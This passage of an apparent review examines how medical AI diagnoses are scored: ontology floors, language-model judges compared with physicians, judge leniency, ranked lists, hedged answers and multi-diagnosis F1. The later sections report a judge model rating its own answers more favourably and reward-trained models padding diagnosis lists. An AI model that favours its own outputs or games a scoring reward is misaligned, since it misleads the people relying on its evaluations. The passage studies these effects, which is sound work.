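$$s^* = \max(s_{\text{judge}}, s_{\text{ontology}})$$

where $s_{\text{ontology}}$ is 0 if there is no floor.

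The final score is the higher of the judge's score and the floor set by the ontologies, so the floor can correct a false reject but not a false accept. Suppose the reference is nephrolithiasis and a weak judge gives "kidney stone" a score of 0. If two ontologies list these names as synonyms, the floor raises the score to 1.00. Now suppose the reference is tuberculous meningitis and the judge gives "cryptococcal meningitis" 0.85, treating the wrong organism as a wrong detail. The score stays at 0.85 even if the program finds no relation that sets a floor.

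A floor, like the ontology score in *CaseScope*, can therefore correct false rejects but not false accepts. It can also add false accepts if the ontology contains a mistake or links diseases that a clinician wouldn't count as a match, so it is mainly useful with a strict judge. To correct a lenient judge, the program would have to be able to lower a score, and to distinguish diseases that are unrelated from diseases it failed to find. *TrustMed-RL* lowers scores separately in its training reward, which halves the credit for an accepted answer when the ontologies strongly contradict the match.

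### The test on pairs from ORDO

*TrustMed-RL* tested the floor on 100 pairs of diagnoses built from ORDO, giving each pair a target score based on how the two diagnoses were related. Eight language models judged every pair three times. Without the floor, the mean absolute error (the average distance between a judge's score and the target) ranged from 0.057 for the best judge to 0.392 for the worst. With the floor, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.037.

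The table gives the average scores for GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that *TrustMed-RL* uses during training.

| Relation between the diagnoses | Pairs | Target | Judge alone | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 20 | 1.00 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Candidate narrower | 20 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.850 |
| Candidate broader | 20 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.850 |
| Subtypes of one disorder | 10 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.850 |
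| Different disorders in one small group | 10 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| Unrelated disorders | 20 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The improvement is impressive but largely circular. The pairs came from ORDO, and the team's scoring rule turned each relation into a target score. The floor looked up many of the same relations in ORDO and assigned the same scores, so it was almost certain to match the target whenever it found both entries. *TrustMed-RL* itself describes this as "partly a self-consistency test". The result isn't entirely predetermined, because the floor also uses MedGen and MONDO.

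The pairs also use ORDO's own names, which makes the lookup easier than it would be for a model's answer. A model might write "probable early nephrolithiasis, left-sided", and the program would first have to find the disease in that phrase. The test shows that the program applies the scoring rule consistently to ORDO's names, but not that physicians would agree with the rule.

In the row for subtypes of one disorder, GPT-4.1-mini gave the pairs almost no credit, and the floor raised all of them to 0.85. The test counts this as correcting a large error. But *MeDxAgent* rejects sibling subtypes. Under its rule, GPT-4.1-mini would have been right about nearly all of these pairs, and the floor would have turned those correct rejections into false accepts.

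The floor added some false accepts even by *TrustMed-RL*'s own rule. Without the floor, GPT-4.1-mini correctly gave 0 to all ten pairs of different disorders from the same group. With it, these pairs averaged 0.170, which is what two pairs at 0.85 and eight at 0 would produce. They account for all of this judge's remaining error. The floor also raised the other seven judges' scores for different disorders.

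### The test with physicians

The second test is less circular. The team selected the 200 pairs on which the judges disagreed most. Two senior physicians and two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Baichuan-M3-Plus, labelled them on the four-level scale. The team kept a pair if one label received more votes than any other and at least two of the four raters chose it, including at least one physician. This left 139 pairs. One physician and one model could therefore outvote the other physician, so the final labels don't rest on clinical judgment alone.

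The floor made little difference on these pairs. The error fell from 0.334 to 0.321 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.269 to 0.262 for GPT-5-mini, which *TrustMed-RL* also uses as a judge. As before, GPT-4.1-mini chose exactly the right level in 46.0% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 51.1%. Across all eight judges, the error fell for five and rose slightly for three. Exact agreement rose for two, fell for four and stayed the same for two.

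The second test is weak evidence for using these two judges with the floor, although *TrustMed-RL* takes the two tests together as support for doing so. Claude Sonnet 5 without a floor had an error of 0.249, lower than that of any judge with one, and adding the floor raised its error to 0.257. A better judge would have improved GPT-4.1-mini's results much more than adding the ontologies did.

Still, a test of the most disputed pairs may understate the floor's benefit. The floor helps most when a judge misses a synonym that the ontologies contain, and such pairs may be rare among the hardest ones. The better judges also had less to gain, since Claude Sonnet 5 already scored synonyms in the ORDO pairs 0.993 on average without it. A random sample of model answers, graded only by physicians, would show how often the floor changes a verdict in ordinary use and how often the change is correct.

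## Language models as judges of the match

Many research teams use a language model alone, without an ontology, to judge whether the diagnoses match. They choose the model, how much of the case it receives, its instructions and the format of its answer. Each choice can make the judge stricter or more lenient.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge needs at least the tested model's diagnosis and the confirmed diagnosis. In *Beyond English benchmarks*, the judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It compares the tested model's diagnosis with the one in the original case report and returns "correct" or "incorrect" with a short justification.

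*ASCENT* tests diagnosis step by step as findings come in. It gives its judge, GPT-4.1, everything the tested model received, including the findings so far and the diagnoses suspected at earlier steps. This context matters because the reference diagnosis can be broad early in a case, when the evidence may support only "respiratory disorder". If an answer lists several diagnoses, the judge classifies each one separately and compares it with every reference diagnosis for that step.

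A judge that is given the whole case file, like Nori and colleagues' judge, may work out its own diagnosis and accept a plausible answer that differs from the reference. Hospitals also often can't send patient records to an outside company. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues couldn't send the Boston emergency patients' case text to external services, so a judge that needed it would have had to run on the hospital's own computers.

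The judge can have even less context when questions are about images. *GRASP* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer short questions about medical images, such as which disease an X-ray shows. The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, checks whether the model's answer and the reference answer mean the same thing, but it is not given the image.

| Judge | Case information | Instructions | Output |
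|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b in *Beyond English benchmarks* | None described for this task | Short definitions of "correct" and "incorrect" | Correct or incorrect, with a justification |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Dong and colleagues | No image | Decide whether the answers mean the same | Same or different |
| GPT-4.1 in *ASCENT* | Findings and suspected diagnoses so far | Four classes, with examples of answers that are too specific or too broad | One class per diagnosis |
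| o3 in Nori and colleagues | Full case file | Physicians' five-level rubric | Grade from 1 to 5 |

A program has to read the judge's output, and this step can fail too. The *ASCENT* team ran its judge five times on each answer at temperature 0, which makes a model's output more repeatable. The judge still sometimes left out the required formatting or returned more verdicts than there were diagnoses, and the team had to correct the results. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues replaced any missing grade with the one furthest from the physicians' grade, so a judge that fails only to produce a readable number can appear to grade diagnoses poorly.

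### Short definitions and a full rubric

The two definitions in *Beyond English benchmarks* are enough to judge many answers. In one report, the reference diagnosis was neuro-chikungunya, a disease of the nervous system caused by the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Given the English version, DeepSeek-R1 answered "Acute Flaccid Myelitis due to enterovirus infection", which names the wrong virus. Given the Portuguese version, it answered that the patients had neurological complications of chikungunya infection. The judge rejected the first answer and accepted the second, although it was much longer than the reference.

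The judge also rejected an answer from another model, o3-mini, that described inflammation of the brain and spinal cord after an infection but didn't name the virus. That is reasonable if the diagnosis has to include the cause. But a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish o3-mini's answer, which left the cause open, from DeepSeek-R1's English answer, which got it wrong. On Nori and colleagues' rubric, o3-mini might have received a 3 and DeepSeek-R1 a 2. Both would still fall below the cut-off of 4, but the grades would show that o3-mini's answer was closer.

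The rubric's emphasis on management also helps the judge decide borderline cases. Accepted synonyms, such as "Hodgkin lymphoma" and "Hodgkin's disease", count as equivalent. With short definitions, the verdict on a true but broader answer depends more on which model is judging.

The main finding of *Beyond English benchmarks* is that all four tested models were more accurate in English than in Portuguese, by 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, could produce such a gap by rejecting correct Portuguese answers more often than correct English ones, even if the models diagnosed equally well in both languages. The gap largely disappeared when the models listed several possible diagnoses and a program matched them to a medical catalogue. It also disappeared for treatment plans, which three language models graded, so a general bias against Portuguese seems less likely. Physicians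 could settle this by checking a sample of verdicts on diagnoses in each language.

### The o3 judge compared with physicians

Physicians disagreed with Nori and colleagues' judge on only five of the 112 diagnoses they checked. Half came from the team's most accurate diagnostic system and half from the physicians who had attempted the same 56 cases, with one physician's answer chosen at random for each case. The team converted all the grades to "correct" or "incorrect" before comparing them.

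If each diagnosis had one physician verdict, the published kappas (0.70 for the system and 0.87 for the humans) are possible only if three of these disagreements were among the system's answers and two among the humans'. Raw agreement would then be almost the same, at 53 of 56 for the system and 54 of 56 for the humans. Kappa was lower for the system because nearly all its answers were correct.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how often the judge was too strict. Four of the five disagreements were false rejects. The judge must have rejected six or seven of the system's 56 diagnoses, and the physicians would have accepted two or three of those. So when this judge rejected an answer from a very good system, it was wrong at least a third of the time.

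| | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| System's diagnoses | 49 or 50 of 56 (88% or 89%) | 52 or 51 of 56 (93% or 91%) |
| Human diagnoses | 9 or 8 of 56 (16% or 14%) | 9 or 10 of 56 (16% or 18%) |

Two sets of counts fit the published figures, and the table gives both, in the same order in every cell. Under either set, the system leads the human physicians by more than 70 percentage points, so the judge's errors can't explain its lead. Those errors matter more when two systems have similar scores. Nori and colleagues report 78.6% for o3 used alone and 79.9% for a low-cost version of their system, a difference of 1.3 points. On the 56 cases, the judge underestimated the best system's accuracy by about 2 to 5 points. If it were slightly stricter with one system's style of answer than with the other's, the order of the two systems could change.

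### Errors on near-differences

Five disagreements are too few to show what kinds of answers a judge gets wrong. Dong and colleagues designed their check to include many difficult pairs. They selected 70 pairs of answers that their judge had classified as the same, 60 that it had classified as different although the answers were close, and 70 random pairs with different answers. Two physicians independently labelled all 200. They could see the image and the question, but not the judge's verdict.

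| Type of pair | Pairs | Physicians agreed with each other | Judge agreed with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge said "same" | 70 | 67 | 66 of 67 |
| Close, but judge said "different" | 60 | 46 | 36 of 46 |
| Random different answers | 70 | 66 | 66 of 66 |
| All | 200 | 179 | 168 of 179 |

The judge made 11 errors on the 179 pairs where the physicians agreed. Ten were false rejects, all on close pairs, and one was a false accept. The judge was stricter than these physicians, and its errors were mostly about how specific an answer has to be to count as a match.

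The overall agreement of 94% doesn't estimate how well the judge would do on ordinary answers, because Dong and colleagues chose the mix of pairs. It also excludes the 21 pairs on which the physicians disagreed, 14 of which were close pairs. The check measured the judge together with a fixed blocklist of its known errors, including errors about specificity, which the team had collected during development. Many of the questions asked for an organ, a procedure or a type of scan, so the result may not carry over fully to diagnoses.

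Even a strict language-model judge can improve greatly on exact matching, which only compares characters. Dong and colleagues scored several medical models both ways on open-ended questions from OmniMedVQA, a collection of questions about medical images. Exact matching gave Fleming-VL-8B 16.9% and MediX-R1-8B 3.3%. The language-model judge gave them 19.4% and 23.2%, which reversed their order. MediX-R1 had apparently given many correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

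*ASCENT* compared two language models with each other, rather than a model with physicians. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 often disagreed about which answers were overly specific or overly broad. Merging these two classes into a single class for the wrong level of detail raised agreement only from 84% to 85%, because one model seldom labeled an answer too specific when the other labeled it too broad. More often, they disagreed about whether the difference in detail mattered at all.

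GPT-5.2 was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. If only a correct match counts, it accepted 28 of the 88 answers that GPT-4.1 had rejected and rejected 5 of the 225 that GPT-4.1 had accepted. *ASCENT* reports that switching the judge to GPT-5.2 raised the F1 score by 0.08. F1 combines the share of suggested diagnoses that are correct with the share of reference diagnoses found. The 0.08 increase is much larger than the 0.01 gap between two of the models tested as diagnosticians, GPT-5.2 (0.53) and a specially trained 32-billion-parameter model (0.54).

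*ASCENT* nevertheless concludes that its rankings are stable, mainly because only 2 of the 313 verdicts moved between "correct" and "incorrect for some other reason". The rankings would be stable if the more lenient judge, GPT-5.2, raised every model's score by a similar amount. But it would raise the score of a model that often gives slightly too much detail more than that of a model whose wrong answers are unrelated diseases.

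The study's highest agreement figure, a kappa of 0.78, also depends on treating the four classes as an ordered scale, with "overly specific" closer to "correct" than "overly broad" is. There is no general medical reason for that order, and without it kappa is 0.62. Neither figure shows which of the two models was right, and *ASCENT* leaves a full human review of the verdicts to future work.

### One rubric, different strictness

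Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues made a much larger comparison with physicians. Their GRAND-ROUNDS collection contains 5,250 answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They tested judges on five tasks. Two used the Bond score to grade lists of diagnoses, one for the New England Journal of Medicine conference cases and the other for the Boston emergency patients. The remaining three graded diagnostic reasoning, treatment decisions and consultation notes.

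Eight language models received the published scoring instructions but no examples of physicians' grades. On the conference cases, physicians gave a mean score of 88% of the maximum, compared with 80% for GPT-5, 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. All three models were stricter than the physicians. Claude was the strictest, averaging about 3.6 Bond points, compared with about 4.4 for the physicians.

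Claude, which had been strict in the other task, was the most lenient of the three models with the emergency patients. It gave a mean of 82%, compared with 78% from the physicians. Both tasks used the same Bond score instructions.

One possible explanation is the kind of diagnosis. Conference cases often end in a rare disease whose long name includes a cause or a site, so a literal judge can find many details missing from an answer. A patient admitted from an emergency department is more likely to have a common disease with a short name. The physicians may also have applied different standards. A judge that followed the scale's wording more closely than they did, for example on the "syphilis" answer described earlier, would appear too strict. For the emergency patients, the two graders had read the entire record and may have noticed omissions that a judge without it could not.

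Results on the other tasks were similarly mixed. When grading diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point rubric, Gemini gave the same mean as the physicians, 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. This rubric was the most detailed of the scales, so detailed instructions didn't ensure that the models graded alike. On the consultation notes, Gemini was more lenient than the physicians, giving 91% against their 86%.

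Larger models didn't reliably agree with the physicians more often than smaller ones. On the conference cases, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, agreed with the physicians' grades as often as GPT-5 (87%) and more often than Claude (74%).

### What agreement within one point leaves out

These percentages count a judge's grade as agreeing with the physicians' if the two are within one Bond point of each other, so a 5 for an exact diagnosis agrees with a 4 for a very close one. A judge that gave a 4 to every list the physicians gave a 5 would therefore have 100% agreement on those lists. But if a study used that judge's grades and counted only 5s as correct, as Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman did in their test of GPT-4, it would count all of those lists as incorrect.

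A 3 and a 4 also count as agreement, even when the cut-off lies between them and the choice of grade therefore changes the model's accuracy. A 2 and a 0 count as disagreement because the scale has no 1, but choosing between them doesn't change accuracy, since neither grade counts as correct under any usual cut-off.

A judge can also score well on this measure simply because most answers are good. The physicians' mean score on the conference cases was 4.4, which is possible only if at least about 80% of the lists received a 3, 4 or 5. A program that gave every list a 4 without reading it would therefore agree with the physicians at least about 80% of the time, which is more than Claude's 74% and close to the 82% of Qwen3-32B, another open model.

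Kappa would be 0 for such a program. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues report a kappa that squares the distances between grades, unlike the linear-weighted kappa described earlier. A disagreement between 5 and 4 counts as 1, and one between 5 and 0 counts as 25. Large errors therefore dominate this kappa, and it also does little to show whether a judge can separate exact from very close diagnoses.

| Judge | Conference cases: within one point | Kappa | Emergency patients: within one point | Kappa |
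|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 0.56 | 91% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.62 | 86% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 0.65 | 87% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 0.55 | 87% | 0.68 |
| PrecepTron (Qwen3-32B after training) | 92% | 0.71 | 91% | 0.60 |
| Two physicians with each other | 92% | 0.68 | 88% | 0.66 |

The kappas show that the models did much more than give every patient a 4. For the emergency patients, all four untrained models in the table had a higher kappa with the physicians' final grade than the physicians had with each other. This comparison slightly favours the models, because a final grade often reflects a discussion between two physicians and so varies less at random than a single physician's first grade.

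For a study that reports accuracy, the numbers of false accepts and false rejects at the chosen cut-off would be more useful than either measure.

### Calibrating a judge to physicians' grades

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues built a judge, PrecepTron, by further training Qwen3-32B on physicians' grades. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. For most tasks, they trained on 20% of the cases and tested on the rest. They trained one set of added parameters for both the conference and emergency cases because both use the Bond score.

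Most answers in the collection have high grades, so a model could learn to give high grades to everything. To prevent this, the team repeated answers with less common grades up to five times during training. Without this step, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although agreement hardly changed.

Training raised agreement on the conference cases from 82% to 92%, the same as between two physicians. On the 19-point reasoning rubric, training on 93 graded answers from only two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Those answers probably taught the model how generously these physicians graded, since there were too few to teach it much medicine.

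Putting examples in the prompt worked less well. With five graded answers, Qwen3-32B improved on some tasks but fell from 76% to 67% on the consultation notes. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that produces the closest agreement with the physicians, lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

On the conference cases, the average of the grades from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians 83% of the time, less often than GPT-5 alone. All three models were stricter than the physicians on those cases, so averaging their grades couldn't remove the bias.

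Calibrating a judge doesn't always improve it. For the emergency patients, PrecepTron agreed with the physicians within one point more often than the untrained Qwen3-32B did, but its kappa was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.68. It seems to have made fewer moderate errors, but either made more large ones or distinguished less between good and bad lists. The lower kappa may be partly due to using the same added parameters for the conference cases, which the physicians graded more generously.

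A calibrated judge also reproduces its panel's scoring habits. In one conference case, the reference diagnosis was a fistula (an abnormal passage) between the gullet and the sac around the heart, which had formed after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5 saw only the opening words of the case and suggested an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation alone, and atrial flutter, and PrecepTron gave this list a 5.

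Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues call the grade borderline and suggest that it may reflect the physicians' lenient grading. It looks more like a plain false accept. Atrial fibrillation appears in the reference only as the reason for the procedure, and none of the three suggestions would lead a doctor to the fistula, which is an emergency.

PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies from the answers alone, without new human grading. This is useful evidence that it learned the original physicians' standards, especially because the team excluded the cases used for training. But if those physicians were too lenient, PrecepTron would be too. It would be more informative to train a second version on grades from specialists or from another hospital and see which findings change. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues propose this but haven't yet reported a result.

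### Lenient judges when there is no reference

The judges used by Nori and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues were strict, as were most of the untrained models on the conference cases. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found lenient judging in a different kind of task. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and had four models answer the shortened versions. An answer was appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked for clarification, and inappropriate if it responded confidently as though nothing were missing.

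Four language models judged the answers, and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 without knowing who had written them. One clinician considered 52% of the sample appropriate and the other 70%.

| Judge | Answers it considered appropriate | Difference from the stricter clinician, in percentage points | Difference from the other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 | +14 |
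| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 | +2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 | −4 |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 differed by more than chance could easily explain. The two clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of just 0.47, so how lenient a judge appears depends heavily on which clinician it is compared with.

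These judges had no reference answer and were deciding whether a response was cautious enough for the information available, not whether diagnoses matched. A fluent answer with a brief warning may look cautious enough to a model, while a clinician notices that it still recommends a treatment. A judge with a reference can compare the two texts and find missing words, which may make it stricter. This would explain much of the contrast between the studies, but not Claude's leniency with the emergency patients, for whom a reference was available.

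Afrasyab also checked the 33 different messages behind the sample of shortened conversations and found that 24 broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered safely. However, the gap between the judges and the clinicians' majority view was larger among answers to clinical questions that really did lack necessary information than in the whole sample, so the judges' leniency wasn't limited to the flawed items.

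A team can make a lenient group of judges stricter by requiring more of them to accept an answer. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected. When Afrasyab counted an answer as appropriate only if all four judges accepted it, this number fell to 8, while wrongly rejected answers rose from 1 to 3. The same rule could help with diagnoses if the judges wrongly accept different answers. It would make the judging worse on the conference cases, where the untrained models were already too strict.

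### Judges that grade their own model's answers

A judge may also favour answers from its own model or another model by the same company. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own answers appropriate, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. Part of this difference arose because GPT-5.5 was more lenient towards all the models' answers. About 11 percentage points remained after adjusting for that, although with 50 conversations the estimate for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when all four judges voted.

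Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues looked for the same bias and found no systematic sign of it. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each answered the cases from four of the study's tasks and then graded all the answers, including their own. These tasks came with scoring instructions and, for the conference cases, a confirmed diagnosis. Perhaps a model is less likely to favour its own style when it has to compare answers with a fixed standard.

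The question also arises for Nori and colleagues, because they used o3 both as the judge and as the model behind their system's main results. The physicians' check is somewhat reassuring, since the judge accepted fewer of the system's diagnoses than the physicians did. A team can avoid the question by choosing a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test.

### Whether leniency belongs to the model, the prompt or the task

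Neither the model nor the prompt alone determined how lenient the grades were. In the two tasks that used the Bond score, Claude's grades were 17 percentage points lower than the physicians' on the conference cases but 4 points higher on the emergency patients. Models given the same instructions also differed from one another, with mean grades 9 points apart on the conference cases and 17 points apart on the reasoning rubric.

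The judge model and the prompt both affect the result. *TrustMed-RL* gave eight judges the same pairs of diagnoses and the same scale, but their average errors without the ontologies differed widely. The two prompts that Lopez and colleagues wrote would lead the same model to different verdicts on "vasculitis" for Takayasu arteritis. The task also affects the result, because it determines how detailed the reference diagnoses are, who wrote the answers and which physicians set the standard.

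Leniency is therefore best understood as specific to a judge, its prompt, the panel it is measured against and the set of cases. The evidence for this is strongest for the untrained models in GRAND-ROUNDS, because those comparisons held the instructions constant. No study described here varied the model, the prompt and the task separately while keeping the same physician graders, so it is less certain how much each factor contributes.

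Researchers can't rely on another team's validation of the same model. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues recommend that at least two physicians grade 50 to 100 answers from the new task, including both weak and strong ones. A sample this size can reveal a large bias but can't measure a small one. Suppose the physicians accept 50 of 100 answers and the judge rejects 5 of those 50. The observed false-reject rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%.

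## Answers that name several diagnoses

When an answer lists ten diagnoses, many match rules accept it if any one of them matches the reference. A longer list is therefore more likely to count as correct, but it gives a doctor more diseases to investigate and less idea of where to start. *H-DDx* (2025) criticizes this kind of scoring because a list can contain the right diagnosis and still be "cluttered with irrelevant or misleading suggestions".

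Answers that name several diagnoses need different rules depending on why they do so. If the researchers asked for a ranked differential, several diagnoses are expected. If they asked for one diagnosis and the model answered "A or B", the answer is a hedge that avoids the question. If the patient has several diseases, a second diagnosis may be correct, and a single diagnosis would be incomplete.

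### Ranked lists and top-k accuracy

The usual measure for ranked lists is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis appears among the first $k$ diagnoses. The judge only has to find the position of the first match, and researchers can then calculate the accuracy for any $k$ within the list's length. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), for example, the judge returns the rank of the correct diagnosis in a list of ten. Top-k accuracy can't fall as $k$ grows, so a top-10 figure from one study isn't comparable with a top-3 figure from another.

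In the study by McDuff and colleagues, Google's model put the correct diagnosis first in 29.2% of 302 conference cases and somewhere in its list of ten in 59.1%, so its first suggestion was wrong in about half of the cases where the list included the correct diagnosis. Internists working without assistance scored 15.9% and 33.6%. Longer lists may explain part of the model's top-10 lead, because it was told to list at least ten diagnoses, while the internists could stop at three and wrote 6.4 on average. But the model also put the correct diagnosis first almost twice as often as the internists did, and a longer list gives no advantage on that measure.

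List length may matter more when comparing two kinds of assistance. Internists who could consult the model included the correct diagnosis in 51.8% of their lists, compared with 44.5% for those who used only search engines and other standard resources. The first diagnosis was correct at nearly the same rate in both groups, 25.2% and 24.3%. The model seems to have helped mainly by adding possibilities further down the list.

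A long list also gives the judge more chances to make a false accept. McDuff and colleagues' judge checked each diagnosis separately. If a list contains $k$ wrong diagnoses, and the judge accepts each with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the probability that the list counts as correct is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

If errors are independent, a judge with an $\alpha$ of 2% accepts a list of ten wrong diagnoses 18% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge is more likely to accept diseases that resemble the reference. McDuff and colleagues found that specialists' ratings gave broadly similar top-k accuracies, so the effect was probably small in their study.

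### GPT-5 with the first forty words of a case

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested how much of a case a model must see before its list of diagnoses gets credit. They used 50 conference cases published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. They gave GPT-5 the opening words of each case, then progressively longer openings, and had PrecepTron score every answer. They counted a case as solved if the list received a Bond score of 5.

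Given 50 or fewer tokens of text (about 40 words, compared with about 1,080 in a full case), GPT-5 solved 21 of 50 cases (42%) with a top-10 list, 7 (14%) with a top-3 list and 6 (12%) with a single diagnosis. Two-thirds of the 21 solved cases therefore depended on the longer list.

One opening was "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". GPT-5's first suggestion was anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis (an autoimmune inflammation of the brain) associated with an ovarian tumour. The reference diagnosis was this encephalitis together with a malignant germ-cell tumour. The only clues were the patient's age and sex, but the disease often affects young women, and it is more likely to appear in a teaching series than on an ordinary hospital ward.

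In another case, a 63-year-old man had fever, cough and vision loss. The reference diagnosis was a widespread infection with an aggressive form of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. GPT-5's third suggestion was an eye infection that had spread from pneumonia, with *S. aureus* or *Klebsiella* as possible causes. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues count this as the exact diagnosis. It looks more like a hedge within a single list entry, because the entry names the two organisms only as examples.

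Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues suggest that models match a few details to a typical presentation and then produce a list good enough to score well. They don't think a lenient judge fully explains the result, although they acknowledge that the verdict on one of their published examples, the fistula case described earlier, is borderline. Doctors also recognise patterns from a few details, but giving credit for any list that includes the confirmed diagnosis doesn't show whether the model used the other thousand words of the case, which contain most of the evidence.

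Researchers could check this by also scoring each model on the opening alone. If a model reaches 80% top-10 accuracy with the full case and 42% with the first 40 words, the rest of the text accounts for a gain of 38 percentage points. The 80% alone would overstate how much the model had learned from the findings.

### Scoring the rest of the list

The simplest way to discourage padding is to limit the number of diagnoses. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) allows at most seven per attempt and compares them with a differential written by a person, using a fixed catalogue of medical concepts. It measures what share of the model's concepts are in that differential and what share of the differential's concepts the model found. A list therefore scores poorly on the first measure if it has the right diagnosis and six irrelevant ones, but also if it has six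 sensible diagnoses that the person left out.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) instead subtracts points for very long lists. If the reference differential has $N$ diagnoses, only the model's best $N$ matches count, and each suggestion beyond 10 or $2N$, whichever is larger, lowers the score by one point. With five reference diagnoses, an eleventh suggestion cancels the credit for one correct match. But a model can still pad its list to ten without penalty, since only its best five matches count.

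Penalties matter more when the score is also used to train the model. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some models trained with a reward for including the right answer wrote excessively long lists. A length penalty shortened the lists but also lowered accuracy, most clearly on ranked lists.

A list can also be good without containing the confirmed diagnosis. A doctor assessing chest pain should consider a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) even if the cause turns out to be a strained muscle. *ClinDEF* (2025) gives full marks for at least three reasonable diagnoses, ranked and supported with evidence, including dangerous but treatable ones. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would judge a list only by the information available when the model wrote it. Under that rule, a model shouldn't lose points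 merely for not ranking the eventual diagnosis first, or gain many for a lucky guess such as the encephalitis in the 19-year-old.

These rubrics come closer to what a doctor needs from a differential, but deciding what is reasonable is harder for the judge than finding a name in a list. McDuff and colleagues had specialists write their own differentials before rating how appropriate and comprehensive the other lists were. Researchers can report such ratings alongside top-k accuracy, as this study did.

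### Hedged answers

If the researchers asked for one diagnosis, marking an answer correct whenever it includes the confirmed diagnosis rewards a model for not choosing. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to appendicitis and 40% to gastroenteritis. If those probabilities are right, it will be marked correct 60% of the time if it answers "appendicitis" and every time if it names both.

Mohamed and colleagues tell their judge to accept an answer with several diagnoses only if it clearly selects or affirms the reference diagnosis. The judge should therefore reject "Appendicitis vs. gastroenteritis", as well as any answer that mentions the right disease only to rule it out or as part of the patient's history. Under the rubric of Nori and colleagues, an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one gets a failing grade of 3, but an answer with a correct and directly related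 addition, such as a complication, can still get a 5.

The table applies these rules to four answers when the reference is appendicitis. The verdicts are illustrations, not results from either study.

| Answer | Credit by inclusion | Mohamed and colleagues | Nori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis or gastroenteritis | Correct | Incorrect | Probably 3, incorrect |
| Appendicitis, with gastroenteritis less likely | Correct | Correct | Depends on whether the judge counts the alternative as a second diagnosis |
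| Appendicitis and migraine | Correct | Probably correct, since the answer affirms appendicitis | 3, incorrect |
| Appendicitis with perforation | Correct | Correct | 5 if the case supports the perforation |

Mohamed and colleagues' rule depends on whether the model commits to a diagnosis, while Nori and colleagues' depends on what else the answer contains. Mohamed and colleagues' rule suits their test, in which the model can question a simulated patient before it has to give a one-line provisional diagnosis. Three resident physicians labelled a sample of these consultations, and the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with their majority verdict on roughly 88% to 90% of the 200 consultations that the team had set aside. That figure covers all kinds of answers, so it doesn't show how well the judge recognises a hedge.

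If every hedge is rejected, a model that is unsure scores best by guessing. Yet "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" could be more useful in an emergency department than a single guess, since it could prompt the doctor to keep looking before sending the patient home. One compromise is to divide the credit by the number of diagnoses. The hedge would then score half a point, which is more than a wrong answer but less than the 0.6 points that choosing appendicitis would score on average in the example.

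### Patients with several diseases

A model that answers "appendicitis and migraine" isn't hedging if the patient has both. Emergency patients often have more than one recorded diagnosis. *EarlyDx*, a test built by Li and colleagues, scores the model's full list of diagnoses against the full recorded list.

The judge, an open model called Qwen3.5-27B, pairs the diagnoses one to one, which means that it can use each diagnosis at most once. It counts two diagnoses as a match if they refer to the same condition, even if one is more specific. If $m$ is the number of matched pairs, $p$ the number of predicted diagnoses and $g$ the number of reference diagnoses, then

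$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{p}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{p+g}$$

Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference diagnoses that the model named. F1 is high only if both are high.

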